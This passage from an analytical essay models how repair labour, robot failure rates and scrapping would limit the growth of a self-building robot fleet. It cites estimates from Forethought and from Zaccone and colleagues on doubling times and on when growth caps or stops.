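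AI could also make human technicians more productive. Forethought estimates a tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour, made up of about a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run organisations and two from more people doing manual work. These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. They don't estimate the gain for repair separately, but a tenfold gain there would support 3.3 more doublings, or about three and a half years of growth at 95% availability.

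Many people might also want repair jobs. Binder thinks more people could move into factories during the early boom, because making physical goods would pay better. But investors would also be competing for construction workers and machinery, so not every new worker would go into repair.

If technicians became ten times as productive and robots did 90% of the repairs, 200,000 technicians could support a billion robots instead of ten million, assuming the remaining repairs were no harder. At 95% availability, the fleet would reach a billion robots in about seven years.

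Each of these gains only postpones the limit. If people always had to do one repair in ten, the technicians' total capacity would eventually limit the fleet's growth. The limit would disappear only if robots eventually took over all the repairs, or if failures became so rare that owners could do without repair.

Owners could scrap every robot the first time it broke. In the simple model, the fleet would then grow only if robots ran for more than about 11,000 hours before failing, because a robot needs that long, 1.25 years, to build its replacement. With the 30,000 hours between failures estimated for Toyota's robots, owners would scrap robots at a rate of 29% a year, and the fleet would double in about 1.4 years. In the model, scrapping a robot also means scrapping its share of the factory, so the real threshold should be lower.

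Human labour could still limit even a fleet of disposable robots, however, if people were needed to deal with jammed conveyors and other stoppages that a new robot would not fix.

### When growth slows, reaches a cap or stops

The stock still grows exponentially, though more slowly, if availability stays constant and A × b is greater than d. For availability to stay constant, repair labour, spare parts and working tools must keep pace with the fleet. Robots that do all their own repairs can meet these conditions even if they fail once a week. If each failure takes ten hours of labour to repair, with no waiting, they would be available 94% of the time. Their doubling time would be about 1.1 years, allowing for the hours they spend on repairs.

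Human repairers limit the fleet's growth if people must keep doing some of the repairs and their capacity grows more slowly than the fleet otherwise would. The number of working robots is then limited to the number of technicians times the number of robots each can support. The working fleet stops growing if both numbers are fixed, but if either keeps rising, it can keep growing, though more slowly than the factories would allow.

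The fleet does not grow if A × b is no greater than d, because it scraps at least as many robots as it builds. This is true even when every failed robot gets the repair labour it needs.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* uses an equation of the same form but lets the number of robots that each robot builds change with the size of the fleet. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel call the ratio of production to scrapping the production–feedback number. Applied to the simple model, it is

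A × b / d

The stock grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With the assumed values, it is 7.6 at 95% availability and 4 at 50%, so availability could fall much further before growth stopped.

That margin can disappear as the fleet grows. A fleet that started with 95% availability would level off at about 40 billion robots if each additional billion reduced production per robot by about 5%, or at about 3 billion if each additional billion halved it. Scarce parts or crowded workshops could cause such a decline, but nobody has measured it because robots do not yet build robots in this way.

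The margin could also be smaller at the start. Zaccone and colleagues compare early robots, many of which fail soon, to a population with high infant mortality. If owners had to scrap 30% of early robots a year instead of 10%, the break-even point would rise from 12.5% availability to 37.5%. A fleet with 95% availability would still double, but it would take 1.5 years.

Robots that at first cannot build enough replacements to maintain their fleet could do so later if a larger fleet made each robot more productive, for instance by revealing faults sooner. Suppose they build only 80 new robots for every 100 scrapped, and each additional ten million robots raises production per robot by about 5%. The fleet would become self-sustaining at about 45 million. Below that size, it would shrink unless factories run by people supplied the difference.

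Such factories could supply many robots. In Zaccone and colleagues' scenario for conventional production, which is based on outside forecasts, the number of humanoids grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. That is an average doubling time of 1.5 years, without any robots reproducing themselves. Rapid growth in the number of robots would therefore not be enough to show that an industrial explosion had begun. We would also need to know how many of the new robots and repairs still depended on people.
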